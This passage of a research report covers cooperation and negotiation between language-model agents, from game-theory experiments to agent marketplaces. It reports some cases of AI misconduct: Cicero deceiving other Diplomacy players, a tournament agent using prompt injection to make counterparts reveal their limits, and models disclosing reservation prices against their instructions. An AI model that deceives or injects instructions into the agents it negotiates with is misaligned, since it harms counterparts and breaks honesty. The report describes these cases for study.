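| Ana's agent: cooperate alone | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Ana's agent: defect alone | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Delegating is never worse for Ana's agent than acting alone, and it is better when Ben's agent delegates too. This works even if the two never meet again. Both must trust the mediator to follow its plan, and the plan has to be a good one, because a mediator that always cooperated for its clients would give 5 points to any agent that stayed out and defected.

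A contract changes the payoffs through payments between the parties. Suppose the agents agree that whoever defects against a cooperator pays the cooperator 3 points:

| | Ben's agent: cooperate | Ben's agent: defect |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's agent: cooperate | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| Ana's agent: defect | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, and any payment above 2 points would have this effect. The payment only moves points from one party to the other, so no value is lost.

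Contracts need somebody who can verify what each side did and enforce payment. They also need something to pay with that both sides value and can transfer. Laboratory time may not qualify if only one side can use a given hour. Tewolde and colleagues cite a 2005 result by Jackson and Wilkie that promises each side makes separately don't produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Tewolde and colleagues instead require everyone to accept a contract before it takes effect, though the parties may still have to bargain over its terms.

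### One proof, unequal results

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all four arrangements can support cooperation. If a game has a Nash equilibrium, such as mutual defection, and another outcome that every player strictly prefers, selfish players can reach the better outcome's payoffs under each arrangement. They do so in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which means that following the plan remains each player's best choice at every point, even after somebody has broken it. Repetition and reputation also need a high enough δ, and this version of reputation must include the records of a partner's earlier partners.

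The proof uses the idea behind grim trigger. Everyone follows the path to the better outcome, and if anyone leaves it, everyone reverts to the original equilibrium. This threat is credible because nobody can gain by deviating alone from an equilibrium. For mediators and contracts, the path also covers how the players propose and vote on a plan.

The result shows that cooperation is possible but not that it is likely, since mutual defection remains an equilibrium under all four arrangements. The proof also covers only the players' own payoffs, so sellers could use the same arrangements to keep prices high.

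The researchers tested five language models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning). The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player game about contributing to a common fund, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each player gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. In the repeated games, δ was 0.8 and the models saw the previous three rounds. For mediators and contracts, each model proposed a plan and the players voted to choose one.

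In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. The last column shows the result of simulated selection over 1,000 steps, in which models that earned more became more common.

| Arrangement | All models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
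| Reputation, with earlier partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The researchers told every model to maximise its own points, which in a single dilemma means defecting. The low score in the first row therefore shows how a capable model behaves when it follows a selfish instruction, not how it would behave if its principal had asked it to be fair. The other rows show how much the surroundings can change that behaviour.

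In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, written for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier for models to understand than reputation. A contract states the new payoffs, and a mediator leaves one decision to make. With reputation, a model has to interpret a partner's history and guess what it predicts. The models did this badly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Tewolde also cautions that the tests cover one or two versions of each arrangement, and that reputation might work better if agents first agreed on how to interpret a record.

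The average score under contracts obscures an uneven split between models. Gemini without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everybody had cooperated, while Claude scored 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice under contracts. The figures after selection also offer only limited reassurance, because selection only changed how common these six models were, and nobody had trained a model to find weaknesses in a contract or a mediator's plan.

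### Sharing a resource that can run out

Larger groups face a similar dilemma when they draw on a common stock. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation of this dilemma. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the fishery has collapsed.

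The group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons per agent. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, they empty the lake in the third month. The lake falls from 100 tons to 40 in the first month and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 in the second and recovers to 40. In the third month the agents try to take 60 tons, but only 40 are left.

GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for twelve months in 53.3% of runs across fishing and two equivalent settings. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and many smaller models used everything up in the first month. Each model had only 15 runs, so the gap between the top two is a single run. When a newcomer instructed to care only about its own profit joined, GPT-4o's survival rate fell to 33.3%, or from 8 runs to 5.

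Piatti and colleagues attribute many of the failures to poor foresight. Survival improved when they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everybody acted the same way, a moral test called universalisation. However, the prompt, as quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), also includes the exact amount above which the resource will shrink. That number may explain more of the improvement than moral reasoning does.

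GovSim is now mainly of historical interest because every model it tested is out of date. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery where each agent needs 7 tons a round and starves once its savings run out. In some runs, the agents could write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. These laws could limit catches, move savings between members or expel a member.

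With a full lake, self-government raised the share of runs in which nobody starved from 52.5% to 75.0%, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.21). When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, the share was 0% without laws and 2.5% with them. The agents often proposed expelling a member but almost always voted these proposals down.

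Two changes each raised the last figure to 27.5%. When Rehm had the models reason at length, all eleven successful groups expelled someone, which still counted as success because nobody starved. When he gave the group a reserve of 100 units, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing it out. The score counts both results as cooperation, although they are very different for the agent that would have been expelled.

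The wording of a ballot also strongly affected how models voted. In a controlled test, they approved an expulsion law 8% of the time when a preview named the member who would be expelled, and 55% of the time when the expulsion would happen only in a later round. A gap remained even when voters saw the law's full source code and most of them described the removal in their own words.

Human groups may handle such pressure better than groups of AI agents. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) had groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents pick apples from six trees, while a program over-harvested and random shocks removed fruit. A tree died if anyone took its last apple. People left more apples and more living trees, and did nearly as well without talking as with it. The agents did much better when they could talk, but still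 not as well as people. GPT-4 is an old model, though, and part of the gap may come from perception, because the agents worked from text descriptions of a scene that people could see.

### Whether reasoning makes models selfish

In a public-goods game, players decide how much to put into a common stock rather than how much to take from it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave seven copies of a model 20 tokens each in each of 15 rounds. The game multiplied contributions by 1.6 and split the total equally. With all seven in one group, a player who puts in a token gets back only about 0.23 of it, but if everybody puts in everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

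In each round, agents also chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions got another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend on rewarding or punishing other members. Each token spent either gave another member 1 token or took away 3. The instructions gave the agents no goal.

This table covers the models with five runs each. A free-rider is an agent that contributes 5 tokens or fewer.

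| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free-riders |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

People in a 2006 experiment with a similar design contributed 18.3 on average, about as much as Llama. But they punished 1.66 times for every reward they gave, while every model rewarded more often than it punished. A group that hardly ever punishes may do well until a determined free-rider joins it.

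Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that models trained to reason cooperate less. According to Tewolde, Li and Shirado (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*. Reasoning may not be the cause of the clear pattern in the table, because all the reasoning models in the public-goods study came from OpenAI and differed from the others in much more than reasoning. o3-mini also contributed more at higher reasoning settings, from 9.3 at low to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 in a single run at high.

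Later comparisons also count against a simple link between reasoning and defection. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models defected in single games with or without reasoning. Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*, tested 41 open-weight models and found no credible difference in cooperation between thinking variants and other models. Larger models came closer to the best joint outcome, as did models prompted to consider what the other players were thinking. A developer therefore can't make an agent cooperative just by choosing a model that reasons less.

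### From games to other settings

The practical value of these games depends on whether cooperation carries over to new situations. A contest at the 2024 NeurIPS conference tested this with Concordia, a simulator in which agents interact through ordinary language. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams wrote agents for five settings: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages forming an alliance, and reality-show contestants playing small dilemma games.

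The organisers then tested the agents with unfamiliar partners in versions the teams had never seen. In some tests the agent joined players who had their own habits, and in others its copies formed the majority and played with a few outsiders. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline that the organisers call the rational agent. Scores were lower in settings that required persuasion, negotiation or discouraging bad behaviour.

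Several participants said their agents had scored much higher in the practice scenarios, so they may have tuned the agents too closely to those scenarios. Every team had to use Gemma 2 9B, a small model even then. The contest is therefore better evidence about the instructions and memory that designers add to a model than about what a current model can do.

Kumar and colleagues compared models' behaviour in economic games with their results at work. The 41 models, with up to 70 billion parameters, first played six games. Each model then staffed four small teams that analysed a dataset and wrote a scientific report. The teams shared a budget of between $0.50 and $10, so one team's spending could leave too little for the next. The researchers ran 17,388 simulations and adjusted for model size and scores on standard ability tests.

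The next table shows how much each result, on a scale from 0 to 1, differed for models one standard deviation higher on a given behaviour:

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort when the weakest player sets the result | +0.02 | -0.04 | -0.10 |
| Contribution to the group in a public-goods game | -0.05 | +0.15 | -0.27 |
| Taking from a common pool | -0.07 | +0.65 | +0.04 (not credible) |
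| Taking from a common pool with sanctions | +0.02 | -0.52 | +0.31 |
| Withdrawal in the O-Ring game | -0.02 | -0.16 | -0.23 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that games can be used to screen models before longer trials. A full set of games takes a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for one scientific task. But only one behaviour was associated with worse results on all three measures, and models that were generous in the public-goods game produced less accurate and less complete reports. The large, opposite coefficients for the two common-pool games also look like the result of including two closely related predictors in one regression.

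Even the consistent result is hard to interpret. In the O-Ring game, players withdraw units from a shared pool to improve their own work, and one poor contribution can ruin the group's output. The researchers treat low withdrawal as conserving a shared resource. But by the game's formula, the players fail if all ten withdraw 5 units and succeed if they each withdraw 6, so the group sometimes needs players to withdraw more.

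The margins of error are also probably too narrow. Each model has only one profile, so the thousands of simulations compare just 41 cases, and the analysis has no separate term for other differences between models. The games may help a team decide which models to try first, but a trial on the actual work is a better test.

### How people treat a cooperative machine

Ben may also deal with Ana's agent himself, and people don't always treat a machine as they would a person. Karpus and colleagues ran nine experiments in which people played economic games with either another person or an AI agent (*Algorithm Exploitation*, 2021). The participants expected the AI to be as cooperative as a person but returned its cooperation less often, so distrust can't explain the difference.

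Whether people cooperate less with artificial agents than with other people depends on where they live. In *Human Cooperation with Artificial Agents Varies across Countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues compared the United States and Japan. American participants cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, while Japanese participants treated both alike. This rules out a universal human reaction, but a comparison of two countries can't show which cultural difference matters.

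A machine partner can also lose its advantages when people know it is a machine. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues (2019) had about 700 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a person or a program, and varied what they told participants about the partner. The program was better than people at getting participants to cooperate, but it lost this advantage when participants knew it was a program. They remained biased against it even as they experienced its cooperation over many rounds.

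Hiding from Ben that the agent is a machine would restore the lost cooperation, but it would deceive him. The 2019 and 2021 experiments predate everyday work with language models, and Ben may behave differently if he knows that Ana bears the loss. Still, if the agent releases its spare hours whatever Ben does, he gets 5 points for defecting and 3 for cooperating. A contract that took 3 points from him for defecting would leave him with 2, so he would do better by cooperating even if he felt no obligation to a machine.

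## How language-model agents negotiate

A contract that takes 3 points from a defector would make Ben cooperate, but somebody has to propose it, and Ben or his agent has to accept it. Either side may want a different penalty or something in return, so they negotiate the terms. Language models now negotiate fluently, but not always well.

### From private values to a deal

Suppose Ben has booked the laboratory for Friday, and Ana wants to take over the booking in exchange for money from her project's budget. Keeping the day is worth $300 to Ben, and Ana could rent an outside laboratory for $500. At the start, each agent knows only its own side's figure. These figures set the reservation values, so Ben's agent should accept no less than $300 and Ana's should pay no more than $500.

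Negotiation courses call a party's best alternative to a negotiated agreement its BATNA. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests adapted from such courses, defines the zone of possible agreement as the deals that both parties prefer to their BATNAs. For Ana and Ben, the zone runs from $300 to $500. A deal at any price in the zone creates a surplus of $200, and the price determines how they split it. At $380, Ana gains $120 and Ben gains $80, so Ana's agent has claimed 60% of the surplus.

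Ana's agent might open at $320, and Ben's might reply with $480. Each then tries to infer the other's limit from its arguments and how quickly it concedes. If Ben's agent makes smaller and smaller concessions, it may be near its limit or trying to appear so. The offers converge until one side accepts or decides its alternative is better and walks away. If Ana could rent the outside laboratory for $250, no price would suit both sides, and walking away would be the right result.

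Some models sometimes accept a deal when they would do better to walk away. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and screened out unreliable ones, partly by testing them on a case with no acceptable deal. Most of the 13 models in the final set almost never accepted a deal worse than their alternative, but GPT-4.1 did so about 2% of the time and ERNIE-4.5 about 5%.

### Trading one issue for another

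When only the price is open, one side's gain is the other's loss. A second issue can change that. Suppose the agents also have to divide next week's morning hours and the technician's time:

| | Worth to Ana | Worth to Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Morning hours | 60 | 20 |
| Technician's time | 20 | 60 |

If Ana and Ben split the mornings and the technician's time equally, Ana gets 30 + 10 = 40 and so does Ben. If Ana takes all the mornings and Ben takes all the technician's time, each gets 60. Negotiators call this kind of exchange logrolling.

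The mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for choosing among possible deals in 1950. Call the parties' payoffs from a deal u_A and u_B, and their payoffs without one d_A and d_B. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises

(u_A - d_A) × (u_B - d_B).

If both get 0 without a deal, the product is 40 × 40 = 1,600 for the equal split and 60 × 60 = 3,600 for the trade. Giving Ana half of the technician's time as well as the mornings would lower the trade's product to 70 × 30 = 2,100. Giving her everything would lower it to 80 × 0 = 0.

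Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. It leaves no Pareto improvement unused, and it treats parties in identical positions alike. The chosen deal also stays the same if one party measures its payoffs on a different scale, or if a deal the rule did not choose becomes unavailable. The rule identifies a reasonable agreement, but two agents that hide their values from each other still have to find it.

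Zhu and colleagues measured how much of the available surplus negotiators find in a job negotiation with several terms. They compared 23 pairs of business students with pairs of agents running on the same model. Some agents had a planning aid that made the model track what the other side seemed to want and set a goal and tactics for each round. In the table, 1 is the largest possible surplus.

| Negotiators | Without the aid | With the aid |
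|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.874 | not tested |
| GPT-5 | 0.960 | 0.970 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.805 | 0.895 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.800 | 0.903 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.754 | 0.860 |

GPT-5 did significantly better than the students even without the aid, while the other three models did significantly worse. With the aid, no model did significantly worse than the students. Planning helped the weaker negotiators most, a finding that matters more now than the scores because all these models have successors.

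### From fixed protocols to free text

Besides its fixed protocol, an older negotiating program usually had an explicit utility function, a formula that gives every possible deal a score. The program could then calculate how much to demand at each moment. If its best deal scores 1, its reservation value is r and the deadline is T, a common rule sets the target at time t to

r + (1 - r) × (1 - (t/T)^(1/e)).

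The number e controls how early the program concedes. With r = 0.4 and half the time gone, the target is 0.98 for a firm program with e = 0.2, 0.7 for one with e = 1, and 0.48 for a soft one with e = 5.

A program of this kind doesn't forget its limit or reveal it in conversation. But if Ben's agent suggests lending Ana a technician, the program can't evaluate that offer unless its designers included technicians in the formula.

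Researchers still develop automated negotiators. The organizers of ANAC, a competition for these programs, expect the 2027 edition to include leagues for bargaining with other agents, with people and in a supply chain. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* scores agents on the deal they reach and how well they mislead their opponent.

A language model, by contrast, can discuss the technician immediately, but nothing guarantees that its messages fit its principal's values. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), which compares people with several small OpenAI models, reports that the models often disclosed their reservation price early when selling, although their instructions forbade it. One solution is to let a separate planner choose the moves and a language model write the messages.

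### Cicero: a planner that could talk

Meta's Cicero combined a language model with strategic reasoning in 2022 to play Diplomacy. Seven players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them at the same time, and they are free to break their promises.

Cicero's planner used the board and the conversations to predict what each player would do. It then looked for moves that would do well against those predictions without departing too far from how people play, since human allies might not understand a plan that no person would choose. This gave Cicero intended moves for itself and for the player it was writing to.

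A dialogue model, trained on messages from about 40,000 human games, turned these intentions into a message. Filters then removed messages that made no sense given the state of the board or that would damage Cicero's position. The planner revised its predictions as replies came in, and the process repeated. Across 40 online games, Cicero scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

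Meta described Cicero as largely honest because its messages were supposed to match its plans when it sent them. But Cicero could change its plans after making a promise. Park and colleagues also dispute Meta's description in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one game they cite, Cicero, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England that it would help defend that area. Partners need promises that still hold after the next round of planning, and Cicero's design didn't provide them.

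Cicero's success is also weaker evidence of persuasive skill than it seems. In a 2024 study, Wongkamjan and colleagues had people play about two dozen more games with it. They concluded that it won through strategy and that its communication remained limited, partly because it had difficulty with persuasion and deception.

### A tournament of 180,000 negotiations

Cicero needed a purpose-built planner, but a user can now create a negotiating agent by writing instructions for a general language model. To find out which instructions work, researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins University held a tournament modelled on Robert Axelrod's (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025, *Advancing AI Negotiations*). The 278 entrants, from more than 40 countries, designed agents that negotiated with each other 180,098 times.

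According to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, the tournament took place online in February 2025. Entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, and 254 agents then competed over the price of a table. After seeing how their agents had done, 197 entrants submitted final versions, which negotiated a rental contract, an employment contract and the price of a chair. Both contracts covered several issues, so agents could concede on one issue in return for a gain on another.

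In each scenario, each of the 197 final agents negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role, for a total of 38,612 negotiations. All agents ran on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, so differences in average results came from the entrants' instructions.

The organisers scored each agent on the value it claimed for itself, the value the two sides created together, how few messages they needed, and the impression the agent left on its counterpart. A language model rated that impression by answering a questionnaire in the counterpart's role. In a separate check, such ratings correlated moderately with those of human negotiators (r = 0.58).

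GPT-4.5 rated each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning assertiveness and firmness. An agent can be both warm and dominant. One agent, "Therapist 2.0", described in MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), was told to build rapport above all else, then use everything it learned to get as much value as possible. It did well at reaching deals, claiming value and creating it. Another agent, "The Art of the Deal", was told to win by ruthless tactics, but other agents often walked away from it.

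Across all negotiations, warmer agents earned more points for themselves, created more value with their counterparts and left a better impression. In the price negotiations, warmer agents and more dominant agents both claimed more value. But when Vaccaro and colleagues looked only at completed deals in the contract negotiations, warmer agents earned fewer points than colder ones, and their advantage in creating value was no longer significant. More dominant agents earned more points from these deals.

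Warmth therefore seems to have helped mainly by preventing breakdowns. The scoring made breakdowns expensive. In the employment scenario, agents reached a deal 69% of the time and averaged 1,634 points, including the 500 they received when they failed. A completed deal must then have been worth about 2,140 points on average:

0.69 × 2,140 + 0.31 × 500 ≈ 1,630.

An agent could make sizeable concessions and still gain overall if those concessions saved enough deals. If an agent had received 2,000 points for failing to reach a deal, conceding to save one would have made much less sense. Warmth may also matter less when the other side has very poor alternatives because, as Curhan told Walsh, such a party may keep negotiating even if treated coldly.

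The comparison is also correlational. Entrants who wrote warm instructions may have written better instructions in other ways, and GPT-4o mini may respond to politeness differently from other models. Each negotiation was a single encounter, so any resentment an agent caused could not hurt it later. Entrants who took part in both rounds drew the opposite lesson from the preliminary round and made their agents less warm and more dominant for the final.

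The overall winner, NegoMate, planned before it made any offers. Vaccaro and colleagues describe what is evidently the same agent. Its instructions required it to reason in writing about its role and goals, the importance of each issue, its acceptable range and walk-away point, and what the other side probably wanted. It then chose its tactics and kept these notes hidden. This agent earned the most points in the contract negotiations, ranked in the 99th percentile for creating value and left the second-best impression. One entry isn't enough to tell how much of this was due to planning, but weaker models also improved with the planning aid in *PieArena*, which suggests that planning helps.

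Another agent, "Inject+Voss", used prompt injection, which means placing text in an agent's input to make it follow someone else's instructions. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction and led counterparts to disclose the offers they were prepared to make. If a counterpart later proposed something worse, the agent asked how it was supposed to accept that, a technique from the negotiation writer Chris Voss. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. GPT-4o mini's weakness doesn't show that current models would fall for the same trick, but opponents can always attempt prompt injection against an agent that reads their messages.

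### People across the table

When one side is a person, the number of issues seems to matter a great deal. Zhu and colleagues had students at the end of a business-school negotiation course bargain with GPT-5. In 68 sessions about the price of a property, GPT-5 as the buyer claimed 60.3% of the surplus. In the example of Ben's Friday booking, that would mean a price of about $379, compared with $400 for an even split.

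In 40 sessions of a job negotiation with several issues, the students claimed 53.8%, which wasn't significantly different from half. They had just received coaching on this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had its planning aid. The result suggests that trained people could still do about as well as a strong 2025 model, but it is weak evidence about how untrained people would do.

In *From Overload to Convergence*, Parmar and Silpasuwanchai (2026) had 32 participants act as tenants and negotiate with GPT-4, the landlord, over one, three, five or seven issues. Each issue had seven options, and each side saw only its own points. Participants' payoffs, as a share of the maximum, held steady from one issue to three, then fell sharply at five and again at seven. With more issues, participants also took longer to start typing and returned more often to earlier proposals.

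One issue was which services the rent included. Three of its seven options show why good deals are hard to find:

| Included in the rent | Tenant | Landlord | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All utilities except electricity | 55 | 65 | 120 | 3,575 |
| All utilities | 80 | 50 | 130 | 4,000 |
| All utilities and cleaning | 100 | 35 | 135 | 3,500 |

The last option has the highest total but gives the landlord 30 fewer points than the first, so a landlord would want something in return on another issue. If this were the only issue and both sides would get 0 without a deal, the Nash solution would be the middle row. With seven issues, a tenant has to consider such exchanges between issues across 49 options while guessing what the landlord wants.

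Parmar and Silpasuwanchai built a visual aid to take over some of this work while leaving every decision to the tenant. After each offer, the aid updated its estimate of which options the landlord might accept, then coloured a grid to highlight those that were also good for the tenant. A bar showed how close the two sides were to agreement and whom the likely deal favoured.

With the aid, participants' payoffs no longer fell significantly as the number of issues grew. The aid also brought deals closer to the best available combinations, by 12.4 points with seven issues, 8.9 with five, 5.5 with three and 0.1 with one.

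However, every participant did four negotiations without the aid, then four with it. Parmar and Silpasuwanchai argue that people who had seen the aid first could not have returned to negotiating as if they hadn't. That is reasonable, but a second group doing all eight negotiations without the aid would have shown how much people improve with practice. Practice might also help most in the hardest tasks, which would produce the same pattern.

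The write-up also has errors. It reports both that the aid shortened conversations and that it lengthened them, and it gives identical statistics for participants' confidence and their sense of time pressure. The drop after three issues is the better-supported finding because the order of the issue counts varied between participants, but it comes from one rental scenario in which all issues had equal weight.

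Warmth may affect people and agents differently. In *The effect of virtual agent warmth on human-agent negotiation* (2019), participants negotiated with two versions of the same agent. They were more satisfied with the warm version and more willing to negotiate with it again, but its warmth didn't change how often they reached agreement or what they got. In a long working relationship, that willingness may matter more than a slightly better result in the first negotiation.

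### New information, deadlines and more parties

A good deal can stop being good during a negotiation. In the earlier example of the mornings and the technician's time, the Nash solution gave Ana and Ben 60 points each. If Ana finds an outside laboratory worth 50 points to her, d_A rises from 0 to 50, and the old trade now has a product of (60 - 50) × 60 = 600. The new solution gives Ana all the mornings and a quarter of the technician's time, with payoffs of 65 and 45 and a product of 15 × 45 = 675. Ana gains 5 points without using the outside laboratory, provided her agent notices the new option and can convince Ben's agent that it is real.

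Time pressure changes the bargain as well. Suppose each round of delay reduces the value of any deal to a fraction δ of what it was, and the agents take turns making offers. If the agent making an offer can keep a share s of the surplus, the other could reject it and keep s in the next round, which is worth δs today. The first agent must therefore leave it δs, so 1 - s = δs and

s = 1 / (1 + δ).

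With δ = 0.9, the first agent keeps about 53% and the other accepts at once, since waiting would gain it nothing.

This calculation assumes that both sides know each other's values. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests a supply-chain negotiation in which the seller doesn't know how much the buyer needs. In a typical example, two copies of Gemini 3 Pro with δ = 0.9 agreed on the efficient quantity in two rounds, compared with one in the theoretical benchmark. At that δ, an extra round reduces the deal's value by a tenth. Sellers also tended to open with a quantity suited to an average buyer, although a better-designed offer would have helped them learn which kind of buyer they faced.

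A fixed deadline creates another risk for agents that concede late. Under the older concession rule, a firm program with e = 0.2 and r = 0.4 still demands about 0.65 when 90% of the time has gone. If two such programs meet, a slow reply near the end can prevent a deal that both would have accepted.

With more than two parties, there may be no stable agreement. Suppose Ana, Ben and a third colleague, Carla, decide by majority how to divide 120 hours. Ana and Ben agree on 60 each. Carla can then offer Ben 70 and keep 50, after which Ana can offer Carla 60 and keep 60. For any division, some pair can agree on another that gives them both more, so the result depends on the rules about who may propose and when talks end.

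Tests with several agents also need to show that communication affects the outcome. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"* re-examines negotiations among language-model stakeholders and adds a comparison in which the agents can't communicate. Without such a comparison, a high rate of agreement may only mean that an acceptable deal was easy to guess.

### Anchors and needless concessions

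In negotiations between language models, as between people, the first number proposed tends to pull the final one towards it, an effect called anchoring. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) found that anchoring persisted in what were then frontier models, and that making their output more random didn't remove it. The models' offers also clustered on round numbers such as 50, although the best offer could have been any amount. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (August 2026), payment terms stayed close to the opening proposal even when the quantity changed.

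An agent might therefore benefit from naming a price first. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), the average price was lower when the buyer made the first offer than when the seller did. But a good opening doesn't help if the agent then undermines its own position. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer running on GPT-4o mini offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and $450, then returned to $480 and closed the deal.

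Small models may give in when they negotiate. In *LLM Rationalis?*, people opened near the middle of the zone of possible agreement and settled there, at $230,000. Agents running on GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini tended to settle at $225,000, the lowest price the seller could accept. The paper faults the model buyers for opening at that price, but a buyer can hardly do better if the seller accepts it, and the model sellers gave away the entire surplus by accepting.

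Larger models have a subtler problem, which *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) shows with the sale of a car. The agents negotiated ten terms, from the price to the warranty. In some negotiations, one or both sides received a ranked summary of what the other wanted. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition with Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

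The agents understood the summary and mentioned the other side's priorities early in their written reasoning. But when only the seller had this information, the buyer's result improved and the seller's got worse, because the seller used it to please the buyer without asking for enough in return. When both sides had it, their combined score rose only from 1.096 to 1.148, out of a theoretical maximum of 2. The final deal depended much more on the first price than on how much each side valued the different terms.

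Cosentino and colleagues then made the agents name something to give and something to ask for before every offer. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient. This seems to conflict with the success of planning in *PieArena* and in the tournament, but those plans covered goals and the other side's interests as well as the next exchange, and the models and scenarios differed.

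The car experiment may exaggerate the models' willingness to concede. It set each agent's reservation value at its worst permitted contract, so almost any deal was acceptable and the agents had little reason to threaten to leave. An agent with a real alternative might bargain harder.

Older negotiating software suggests a partial safeguard. A separate program can hold the principal's utility function, score each offer before the agent sends it and block any offer below the reservation value. This check could have stopped a seller from going below $225,000, but not from settling at $225,000 when the buyer would have paid more. Keeping the exact limit out of the language model's instructions would also reduce what a prompt injection could make it reveal.

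## Agents that bargain on a person's behalf

A program that blocks every offer below Ana's reservation value protects her only if somebody has entered the right value. In negotiation experiments, researchers usually give the agent that value and a score for each possible deal. But an agent working for a real person has to learn what she owns, what she wants and how much she would pay, often from a few minutes of conversation.

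Say that Ana wants a used bicycle. Several steps lie between her wish and the bicycle, and something can go missing at each one:

| Link | What happens | What can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Interview | Ana describes the bicycle she wants | Whatever she doesn't think to mention, such as the three flights of stairs to her flat |
| Instructions | A model turns her answers into a text for the agent | Priorities: "up to $100" may read like a target instead of a limit |
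| Agent | It searches and bargains | Money, if it bargains badly |
| Counterpart's agent | It answers for the seller | Facts that it withholds or makes up |
| Agreement | The agents settle the price and terms | Ana's chance to object |
| Delivery | Ana collects the bicycle | The match between the description and the bicycle |

### Two markets among colleagues

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) studied the whole process of bargaining through agents, with real people and real belongings. In December 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, set up a second-hand market for 69 of its employees in San Francisco and gave each a budget of $100. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, their prices and how they wanted their agent to behave. The answers shaped the instructions for each person's agent.

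The agents then traded for a week in the company's messaging system. A program picked agents at random, and each one picked could advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. Nobody could step in or approve a purchase, a setup Anthropic says it wouldn't recommend outside an experiment.

Four copies of this market ran in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead of Opus. Only the deals in one of the all-Opus markets were carried out, and participants didn't learn which market it was until they had answered a survey about the results of all four. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 from more than 500 items on offer, and the owners met to hand over the goods.

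Anthropic's *Project Swap*, published in September 2026, was a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and told Claude in a five-minute chat what they liked to read. Their agents then swapped the books on an open trading floor. Participants also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how accurately each agent had inferred their tastes. The researchers later reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions.

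### What the interview misses

In Project Deal, one participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The purchase matched his taste exactly, but the agent lacked the information that he already had one. Answering a question about it would have taken him a few seconds, but agents couldn't consult anyone once trading had begun.

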